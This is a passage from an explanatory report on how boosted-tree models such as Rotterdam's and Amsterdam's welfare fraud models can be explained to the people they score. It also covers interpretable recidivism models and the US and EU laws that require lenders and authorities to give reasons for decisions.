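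The second applicant may also want to know what would have changed the decision. A year at the same address would have raised the score to 6, and the lender would have accepted. For the fourth applicant, a job alone would have raised the score to 4 and a longer stay alone to 2, so the lender would still have refused in either case. Someone who tested one change at a time and looked only at the decision would wrongly conclude that neither predictor mattered.

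Shapley contributions do not directly show what would change a person's score either. In the fever model from the previous section, each symptom contributed 30 points to a score of 80, but removing either one would have reduced the score to 0. To find this out, someone has to run the model again with different values.

A ranking can still rule out a reason for a decision, since a predictor with a relative influence of exactly zero cannot have changed anyone's score. A small influence is not enough to rule a predictor out, because the predictor may matter a great deal for a few people.

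### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used gradient boosting to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later obtained it and published a detailed account of how it worked. The version from 2020 and 2021 had 500 trees, with up to nine splits each, and used 315 predictors. The predictors included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills and caseworkers' opinions, some of them about a person's appearance.

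The model gave each of about 30,000 recipients a risk score between 0 and 1. The city ranked everyone by score and investigated those at the top, about 1,000 people a year on average. Some only had to show documents such as bank statements. Others had their homes visited by investigators, who reportedly went through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could lead to a benefit cut, a large repayment demand or the loss of the benefit.

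Lighthouse Reports sent freedom of information requests to governments across Europe, and Rotterdam was the only city to grant this level of access. The city first released the code, its evaluations of the model, and a list of the predictors with their relative importance. After about a year of negotiation, it also released the model. It refused to hand over the training data, citing privacy, but accidentally included them in a file of charts.

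Age was the most important predictor on the city's list, with nearly three times the importance of the next one. A recipient who saw the list would have learned that the model relied heavily on age, but not whether being young or being old raised the score, or by how much.

### Changing one trait at a time

To find out who scored higher, the journalists ran the model on altered records. For gender, they made two copies of the training data, set everyone to male in one and to female in the other, and scored both. Each person's other values stayed the same, so any difference between their two scores came from the gender entry. The journalists also compared the scores of the actual men and women, who differ in other ways too. They counted a score as high if it was in the top 10 percent.

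| Trait | Comparing actual groups | Changing only the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Being a woman | Average score 0.01 higher | Average score almost 0.02 higher |
| Being a parent | 1.7 times over-represented among high scores | 1.09 times over-represented (one child) |
| Not having passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to score high | More than 1.5 times as likely |

The two comparisons measure different things. Parents often scored high, but mostly because of other things that go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship. By contrast, women's other traits partly offset the penalty for being a woman. Changing only age moved the average score between 0.45 and 0.559, with lower scores for older people.

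About 20 of the predictors concerned language. When the journalists changed all the measures of Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to score high as people with good Dutch. A list of importance scores divides an effect like this among many rows, each of which can look minor.

One of the language predictors was a numerical code for which of 265 languages a person spoke. Many recipients had the code 0, and the city admitted that it did not know what this meant. People with that code were over-represented among those with high scores. For them, even an accurate explanation of the score would have included a reason that nobody could interpret.

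The journalists also changed several traits at once, giving everyone in one copy of the data the profile of a migrant mother and everyone in another the profile of a single Dutch man. People given the first profile were more than five times as likely to score high. The effect of one trait also depended on the others. Being a woman raised the average score by 0.018 for people with children and by 0.022 for people without.

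Like shuffling, this method can create records of people who could not exist. The journalists found more than 130 rules linking predictors, such as that a parent must have at least one child, and changed linked predictors together. Some odd records probably remained, such as people over 60 with a young child. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records that resembled the real ones and got mostly similar results.

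They could not test whether the model made more mistakes about some groups than others, because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. Young people may have broken the rules more often, but the model had little evidence about them. Only 52 people in the training data were under 27, whereas a representative sample of the same size would have had about 880. Age, the most important predictor, was therefore least reliable for the young people it counted against most, and the importance list could not have shown this.

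### Weak accuracy and the city's response

The city's own evaluation concluded that the model was 50 percent better than random selection at finding fraud. In a random sample, investigators had found violations, deliberate or not, by about 21 percent of recipients. If the 50 percent improvement is measured against that rate, about 32 of every 100 people selected by the model had broken a rule, and the other 68 went through an investigation that found no violation. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's accuracy curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". Both judgments can be true, because a model can do somewhat better than chance among the people it ranks highest and still be poor overall at separating people who broke a rule from those who didn't.

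Even if a more faithful explanation had shown someone exactly how their age and language skills produced a high score, the score would still have been weak grounds for searching their home.

Rotterdam accepted the finding of bias and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. It had changed the selection of predictors four times before suspending the model in 2021, and it now considered the language predictors an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The code included a test for over-represented groups, which the city confirmed it had never used.

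Accounts of the suspension differ in emphasis. The city told the journalists that it had found bias it could not remove. According to a news story on the Rainforest Journalism Fund's website, the city acted after outside auditors found that people could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. A question in the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, cites a related finding by Rotterdam's Court of Audit that recipients could not possibly know why the algorithm had selected them.

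The Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit has since advised against using such models to choose whose welfare benefits to re-examine. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, it considers an XGBoost model too complex because the selection has to be explainable at every stage of the decision. It suggests choosing openly from a short list of criteria, such as missed appointments with the city. The list also includes age, the model's top predictor, so the objection is to the model's complexity and not to its use of age.

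### Berk's defence of opaque models

Richard Berk, a statistician and criminologist at the University of Pennsylvania, takes the opposite view. His *Algorithmic criminology* (2013) calls forecasting with large sets of trees a "black box" approach, "for which no apologies are made". Berk argues that accuracy comes first when the aim is to forecast who will commit a violent crime. The predictors serve mainly to locate people with similar histories, and what each one means matters little.

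His main example is a project to prevent killings among people on probation or parole. The model, a random forest of 500 trees fitted to data on more than 10,000 people, forecast who would be arrested for a homicide or attempted homicide, or become the victim of a homicide or shooting. Only about 2 percent had one of these outcomes. The model correctly classified 77 percent of that group and 91 percent of the others.

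Only about one in seven of the people the model flagged went on to be a perpetrator or victim. This was deliberate, because the agencies had decided that missing a case was 20 times as bad as a false alarm. They were satisfied with the results and adopted the model. But the forecast for any one person on the list was probably wrong, so that person has a strong interest in knowing why the model flagged them.

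Berk reported importance scores only to give a glimpse inside the model. He used permutation importance on a forecast of violent crime by people released on parole. Shuffling the number of misconduct charges in prison lowered accuracy by about 4 percentage points, more than shuffling any other predictor. He concluded that behaviour in prison was more useful for forecasting than a person's earlier criminal record, which parole boards might well want to know. He did not use the scores to explain any inmate's forecast, and he cautioned that much of the model's accuracy could not be attributed to individual predictors.

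Berk (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Predictive Policing, and Risk Assessment for Law Enforcement*, responds to the complaint that such models lack transparency by arguing that human decisions are opaque too. Magistrates often give no clear reason for detaining someone, parole boards decide in private, and a judge's stated reasons may leave out unconscious bias. Berk therefore argues that models should be judged against current practice rather than perfection. To examine how a model uses age, an analyst can make one person ten years older, leave everything else unchanged, and see whether the forecast changes.

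The journalists in Rotterdam ran the same test, so Berk and the critics of opaque models agree on how to examine a single case, and neither relies on a ranking. If the analyst looks only at the forecast category, the test can miss an input's influence, because changing one input may not be enough to alter the category, as with the fourth loan applicant. Comparing the underlying scores avoids this problem.

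The comparison with human judgment is persuasive where officials give no reasons, but weaker where they have to give a reason, even an incomplete one, that the person can dispute. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers quotes Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, who says that people who want to challenge a benefit cut "need to be able to pinpoint the reason". Berk's test could supply a reason, but only to someone with access to the model, and it took professional journalists nearly two years to get that access. His defence also depends on the model being accurate, so it would not have helped Rotterdam.

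### Are readable models less accurate?

The defence is weaker if a model that people can read predicts just as well. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, argue that this is likely for recidivism (a return to crime). Many different methods predict it about equally well, an example of the Rashomon effect, so some of the good models may be simple. However, finding them takes a lot of computing.

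Wang, Han and colleagues (2022) ran a larger test of this in *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism*. They used 1,954 records from Broward County, Florida, and about 250,000 from Kentucky, with around 40 predictors describing age and criminal history. The models forecast six types of crime over periods of six months and two years. In Broward the outcome was any new charge, and in Kentucky it was a charge that led to a conviction.

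The table gives the AUC for predicting any new crime within two years (guessing would score 0.5). The last two rows show tools that American courts already use.

| Model | Readable? | Broward | Kentucky |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | No | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Logistic regression with many terms | No | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| Explainable boosting machine | Yes | 0.664 | 0.751 |
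| Additive stumps | Yes | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| Single tree | Yes | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| RiskSLIM | Yes | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| Arnold Public Safety Assessment | Yes | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| COMPAS | No | 0.631 | Not tested |

Additive stumps is a logistic regression on yes-or-no conditions, such as being 24 or younger. RiskSLIM produces a short table of points. Its table for Broward gives a person one point for being 31 or younger, one for at least four earlier misdemeanor charges, and one for any charge in the last three years. The formula 1 / (1 + exp(2 − points)) converts the total into a risk.

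| Points | Risk of a new charge within two years (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 73 |

A 40-year-old with five earlier misdemeanor charges, the most recent last year, gets two points and a risk of 50 percent. Both points come from the criminal record. The person can check this by hand and object if the count of charges is wrong. According to Wang and colleagues, such errors seem to be common in COMPAS, whose formula is secret.

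Readers can also check the paper's claims against its tables. The paper states that none of the RiskSLIM tables for Kentucky uses age, but the two for violent crimes and felonies over two years do.

The Broward results support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that readable models involve no practical loss of accuracy. But in Kentucky, XGBoost was slightly ahead of the best readable model on all 12 forecasts, usually by about one percentage point of AUC. With so many records, that gap is probably real. RiskSLIM, the simplest model, was five points behind XGBoost on the forecast in the table and no better than the existing Arnold tool.

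Berk responds to comparisons like this one by arguing that almost any method can recognise the obviously dangerous and the obviously harmless, while complex models do better on the doubtful cases in between. The AUC covers the whole range, so it could hide such an advantage. He also warns that poor tuning can make complex models perform worse. For Kentucky, the researchers tried only a few settings for XGBoost and just one for the explainable boosting machine, so better tuning could have helped either.

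### Explainable boosting machines

The explainable boosting machine came closest to XGBoost in Kentucky. It is a boosted model in which each predictor has its own curve, and the prediction is a sum:

F(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Here β is a constant and fⱼ is the curve for predictor *j*. The algorithm builds the curves as follows:

1. Fit a small tree to the residuals using only the first predictor, and add a small fraction of its output to the prediction.
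2. Update the residuals and do the same with the second predictor, then with each of the others.
3. Repeat the whole cycle many times.
4. Add up all the trees for each predictor to get its curve.

Ordinary boosting picks the best predictor for each split, while an explainable boosting machine uses each predictor in turn. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary boosting on 4A + 2B used seven trees on A before it first used B. An explainable boosting machine uses both from the first cycle, moving the prediction up or down by 0.2 for A and by 0.1 for B. After enough cycles, these amounts reach 2 and 1. The lender could then read the second applicant's explanation from the model as 3 + 2 − 1 = 4.

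An analyst can read a person's contributions from ordinary one-split trees in the same way. Training on each predictor in turn, as the explainable boosting machine does, mainly changes how the model treats correlated predictors. If the data contain three copies of predictor A, the explainable boosting machine divides A's effect almost evenly among them.

This prevents masking but creates a problem for individual explanations. The fourth applicant, with A and B both 0, would have contributions of about −0.74, −0.66 and −0.60 from the copies of A, and −1 from B. If the lender listed the reasons by size, B would come first, although the copies of A together lowered the score twice as much. The lender would have to add up the copies before choosing the main reason.

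The model can also include curves for a few pairs of predictors, to capture interactions. A pair's contribution depends on both values together, so the lender could not attribute it to either one alone. A readable model can still be long. Wang and colleagues note that explainable boosting machines tend to use many predictors, so a full explanation could list dozens of contributions.

### Amsterdam's trial

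Amsterdam tried a model of this kind to identify welfare applications that needed investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find more real problems among them, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports also examined this model, and the city cooperated from the start.

The model had 15 predictors, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnic background. It flagged applications that scored above 0.56. An investigator could then ask the applicant for bank statements, call them in for a meeting or visit their home, but a flag did not lead to automatic rejection.

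The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the flagged ones, without consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified. The results differed by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch (%) | Not Dutch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, among all applicants | 34.6 | 53.0 |
| Wrongly flagged, among all applicants | 13.7 | 17.7 |
| Wrongly flagged, among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9 | 43.9 |
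| Wrongly flagged, among those flagged | 39.6 | 33.3 |

The model treated applicants without Dutch nationality worse by the first three measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse by the last, because a larger share of their flags were mistakes. A model generally cannot satisfy all such measures at once when groups differ in how often their applications need investigation. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread unjustified investigations evenly. People with a non-Western nationality fared worst by that measure, and were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one.

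To correct this, the city reweighted the training records. Among applications that needed investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to those from people with a non-Western nationality. Among the other applications, it did the reverse. The gap between the two nationality groups almost disappeared, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

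From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all new applications. The bias had reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged than men. The model also led to more investigations but was not much better than caseworkers at finding real problems. In November 2023, the city announced it would shelve the project.

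Part of the problem was the training data, which came from past investigations. Staff had judged more than half of those cases worth investigating, compared with about 7 percent in the city's normal process. The city admitted that these judgments were partly subjective, and a readable model reproduces such judgments as closely as an opaque one. The difference in rates may explain why the model flagged too many people, and a higher threshold could have reduced the number. But the difference does not explain why the bias changed direction, and Lighthouse Reports found no clear cause.

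Being able to read the model solved the problem recipients faced in Rotterdam. With 15 curves, the city could work out exactly how each value had moved an applicant's score and confirm that the model did not use nationality directly. But a curve does not show how common each value is among different groups. If a value adds the same amount to everyone's score but is more common among migrants, the model will flag more migrants. In a written answer to the Tweede Kamer about Rotterdam, the Dutch government acknowledged that such indirect links are harder to recognise than direct ones.

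The city found the bias only because it counted wrong flags separately for each group, which it could also have done for an opaque model. If the city had sent every flagged applicant a list of contributions, a woman with a wrong flag could have checked her details and corrected any errors. But the list would not have shown her that the model wrongly flagged women more often than men.

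## Would a ranking satisfy laws that require reasons for a decision?

A table of relative influence would not satisfy the main American and European laws that entitle people to reasons for a refusal, because those laws require reasons specific to one person's case and the table is the same for everybody. The table has other legal uses, mostly in documenting and auditing a model.

| Law | Who must answer | What they must explain |
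|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act (US) | Lenders | The specific main reasons for this refusal |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act (US) | Anyone who acts on a credit score | The factors that lowered this person's score, in order of their effect |
| General Data Protection Regulation (EU) | Whoever makes the automated decision, which can include a credit agency | How they used this person's data to reach the result |
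| AI Act, Article 86 (EU) | Organisations that use a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

### What American law requires

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending and requires a lender that refuses an application to state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The same duty applies when a lender closes one customer's account or cuts their credit limit. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. The lender must give specific reasons, including the principal ones, and they must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (CFPB, 2024). These reasons help to expose discrimination and let applicants correct a mistake or improve their chances next time.

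The Fair Credit Reporting Act applies more widely, because employers, landlords and insurers also use consumer reports. Anyone who relies on such a report and a credit score to turn a person down must disclose the score and its "key factors", usually no more than four. The Act defines these as the factors that lowered the score of "the particular individual", listed in order of their effect on it.

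A ranking by relative influence does not meet this definition. For the second loan applicant in the previous section, the only key factor would be the recent move, even though the ranking puts a steady job first.

A lender's duty to disclose the key factors behind a credit score is separate from its duty to give specific reasons for its own decision. If the lender's boosted model uses a purchased credit score as one of its predictors, disclosing the key factors behind that score does not satisfy the second duty, according to the official commentary on Regulation B.

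American law does not require a full explanation, however. A lender does not have to say how a factor relates to the risk of default, so a short phrase such as "length of residence" can be enough. These rules do not require a model that people can read, but the lender needs a reliable way to get the right phrases from whatever model it uses.

### Do the CFPB's circulars still stand?

The CFPB published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. Circular 2022-03, of May 26, 2022, covers lenders that cannot tell why their model refused an applicant. ABA Banking Journal's *CFPB to lenders* (2022) reported that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. The law firm Greenberg Traurig (2022) noted that a generic statement that the applicant did not meet the lender's own standards would not be enough.

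Under Circular 2023-03 of September 19, 2023, a lender may not tick the closest item on the checklist of common reasons in the CFPB's sample forms if the real reason is something else. If a lender's model leads it to refuse an applicant because of their profession, giving "insufficient projected income" as the reason would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believes that the profession matters because of future income. If a lender cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague. The lender would need to name the type of shop, its location or the goods.

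Neither circular is in force. On May 12, 2025, the CFPB withdrew both, along with 65 other guidance documents, in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). The CFPB gave general reasons, such as reducing the burden on companies, and did not criticise either circular. It described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" but told staff not to enforce or rely on the documents during a review. Both circulars were still listed as withdrawn in Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining*, last updated on April 2, 2026.

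*Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, treats the CFPB's withdrawal as a major rule. Federal law delays major rules for 60 days after Congress receives them, but Congress did not receive this one until October 2025, five months after its stated effective date. The report notes the discrepancy but does not say that it makes the withdrawal invalid.

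The duty to give reasons still applies, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B. The circulars themselves stated that they could not impose legal requirements on companies. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the withdrawal changed no statute, regulation or official commentary, and that a court may still find a withdrawn circular's reasoning persuasive (NCLC, 2025). Federal enforcement is now less likely, because the CFPB also announced that it would enforce only where a statute requires it to. State officials can still bring cases, and some of these laws allow private lawsuits.

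A trade column by Liput (2026), *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, reports that the CFPB issued a newer circular, Circular 2026-03, on May 5, 2026, and that it requires lenders with machine-learning models to give specific, accurate reasons. The agency's own list of publications, *Recent updates*, does not include this circular. That is weak evidence against the report, because the list also omits the Regulation B rule of April 2026 and, according to the compliance company Ncontracts, the CFPB began removing thousands of pages from its website that May. But a law firm round-up of the agency's news for that month, *Consumer Financial Services Bites of the Month* by Hosie, Johnson and Yarows (2026), does not mention a new circular either.

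Liput's description closely matches Circular 2022-03, including the point about "uninterpretable" models, so the column may have the wrong number and date. A lender should not cite Circular 2026-03 without the official text, and the lender's duties would be the same whether or not that circular exists.

### What the April 2026 rule changed

On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule amending Regulation B, effective July 21. The largest change concerns disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another without an adequate business reason. Regulation B used to state that Congress intended the Act to cover disparate impact, but it now states that the Act does not. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups.

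The CFPB's rule amending Regulation B does not change the duty to give reasons. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) lists the section on refusal notices among the unchanged parts. The same article describes a lawsuit in which the National Fair Housing Alliance asks a federal court to strike down the rule.

The change affects what an auditor of a boosted model looks for. To show disparate impact, an auditor compares refusal rates between groups, as Amsterdam did with wrong flags, and this comparison doesn't use relative influence. The new commentary still prohibits lenders from designing or applying neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected trait with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people. A ranking could show that a model relies heavily on a suspicious predictor such as postcode, but not why the lender included it. Cooley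 notes that state laws and the Fair Housing Act may still make lenders liable for disparate impact.

### How lenders get reasons out of a boosted model

Lenders usually print reasons from a fixed list of phrases, each with its own reason code. With a boosted model, a typical procedure is:

1. Calculate how far each predictor moved this applicant's score, for example with Shapley contributions.
2. Discard the predictors that raised the score.
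3. Add together the predictors that belong to the same reason.
4. Sort the reasons by size and print the first few, commonly up to four.

The first step needs a point of comparison. The official commentary on Regulation B suggests two for scoring systems. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for all applicants or the average for those who only just passed. It can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

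These suggestions carry over neatly to boosted trees with one split each. If fⱼ is the curve for predictor *j*, the predictor's Shapley contribution (in the interventional version) is

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ.

This equals the applicant's points on that factor minus the average points. One of the commentary's two methods uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed.

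Trees with more splits do not give each factor its own points, so the choice of explanation method can change the reasons a good deal. Suppose a model's score is 3A + 2B + 8BC. A is 1 for people with a steady job, B is 1 for people who have lived at the same address for a year, and C is 1 for people with low debts. Each is 0 otherwise, and the eight combinations are equally common. The lender requires a score of 12, so only people with all three pass, scoring 13. The table shows three ways of explaining the refusal of someone who has none of them and scores 0.

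| Method | Job (A) | Address (B) | Debts (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley contribution, compared with all applicants | −1.5 | −2 | −1 |
| Shapley contribution, compared with those who passed | −3 | −6 | −4 |
| Points gained by changing only this value | 3 | 2 | 0 |

A lender that prints two reasons would name address and job under the first method, address and debts under the second, and job and address under the third. All three lists correctly describe the same model and applicant. The first two methods naturally extend the commentary's own, so requiring "substantially similar" results does not determine which list the lender should send.

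Regulation B requires reasons to describe factors that the lender actually scored, so the interventional version of Shapley contributions is safer than the conditional version. The conditional version could lead a lender to tell an applicant that their parents' address counted against them even though no tree used it.

Grouping related predictors creates another problem. If a model has five predictors about recent purchases, each may contribute too little to make the list of reasons unless the lender adds them up. But the natural name for the group is "purchasing history", the phrase that Circular 2023-03 called probably insufficient. One solution is to rank groups by their totals and then name the predictors within them that counted most against the applicant. The lender should define the groups before seeing the results, because otherwise it could choose groups that hide an embarrassing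 reason.

Retraining can also change the reasons, as with the unstable order of income and debt ratio in the earlier section on equally good models. A notice has to describe the model the lender used to refuse the applicant, so a change in the reasons isn't necessarily an error. The lender therefore needs to keep each version of the model, along with its comparison group, for as long as someone might dispute a refusal.

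In a supervisory report from January 2025, the CFPB discussed examiners' findings about car lenders whose models used a very large number of predictors. According to the law firm Hudson Cook, the lenders had not validated that their processes for selecting reasons "produced accurate results". An analysis on LexBlog called the report the CFPB's clearest directions so far on deriving reasons from machine-learning models.

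A lender can validate its printed reasons without knowing the one right list. It can run two methods on the same refusals and count how often the printed reasons differ. It can also change the values behind each printed reason and compare how far the score rises with the rise from changing other values. In the example above, changing the debts alone would not raise the score, changing the address alone would raise it by 2, and changing both would raise it by 10. A check that changes only one value at a time would therefore wrongly reject debts as a reason.

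### Meaningful information in European law

The General Data Protection Regulation restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under Article 15(1)(h), people subject to such a decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in the SCHUFA case that calculating a credit score can itself be such a decision if the company that receives the score relies on it heavily. In that case, the credit agency must provide this information on request, even if a bank or shop makes the final choice.

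In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025, the Court explained what the information has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked the agency how it had reached this result, and the dispute over its answer went through several Austrian authorities and courts.

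The Court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. The explanation has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easy to access, because the person needs to understand the decision well enough to contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard.

This rules out simply disclosing a boosted model's calculations. Sending someone the 2,014 trees of a model like the one for school dropout, with the path their record took through each, would be complete but useless. A table of relative influence is short and easy to read, but it does not describe how the model used that person's data. An agency could include the table as background on which data generally matter, but would still have to explain the individual result.

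The Court also suggested that in a case like this one, it might be enough to tell the person the extent to which different data would have led to a different result. The second loan applicant could learn that a year at the same address would have led to acceptance. That is a better answer than a contribution of −1 because it tells the applicant what to do or dispute. Such an explanation is harder to give in the example with job, address and debts. Changing only one or two of these would not have led to acceptance, so the lender would have to describe all three changes together.

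European and American law therefore point towards different calculations. An American notice lists the factors that counted most against the applicant, and a lender can produce it from contributions. Following the Court's suggestion requires running the model again on altered records, as the journalists did in Rotterdam. The two calculations can give different results, as the table of three methods shows, and a lender that operates in both places may need both.

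Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. The Court did not accept that this always excuses them from giving one. A company that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much to disclose. The applicant may therefore get less than the full explanation.

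### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness and those that public authorities use to decide who gets welfare benefits. A person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right also applies where an official made the final decision with the system's help, a case that the data protection rules often do not cover. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

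A list of important predictors does not give the "main elements of the decision", because it describes the model. The article also requires an explanation of the system's role, which no importance measure covers. An official may have followed the score, overruled it or used it only to choose whom to interview.

In the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit and welfare. The proposal covered parts of Chapter III, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, would keep its date. But Chapter III also defines high-risk systems, so if the rules were postponed, an organisation could argue that nobody can use Article 86 until the definition applies.

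### Where the law has a use for a general ranking

Some rules concern the model as a whole, and a global measure is suited to those. In guidance on model risk issued in 2011 and since revised, American bank regulators asked banks to document their models in enough detail for an outsider to understand how they work and where they fail. A table of relative influence belongs in that documentation, along with the program and measure used to produce it, the number of trees, and the model's accuracy on held-out records.

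An auditor with hundreds of predictors to review can use the table to decide where to start. It makes sense to check the data quality of the predictors the model uses most first, and to ask why a predictor with no obvious link to repayment ranks high. The table is a poor basis for deciding that a predictor is harmless, because a proxy for ethnicity may be spread across many predictors, like Rotterdam's language predictors.

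The AI Act's rules on technical documentation come closest to naming such a measure for credit models. Annex IV requires the provider of a high-risk system to describe the system's general logic and the "relevance of the different parameters". Relative influence and permutation importance are two ways to show this relevance for a boosted model. This documentation goes to regulators, not to the people the system scores.

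The EU's Digital Services Act goes further and requires a general explanation for the public. Online platforms that recommend content or products must state in their terms and conditions the main parameters of their recommender systems and the reasons for those parameters' relative importance. A platform that ranks items with boosted trees could start from a global importance table, but it would also have to explain in plain language why the top predictors matter more than the rest.
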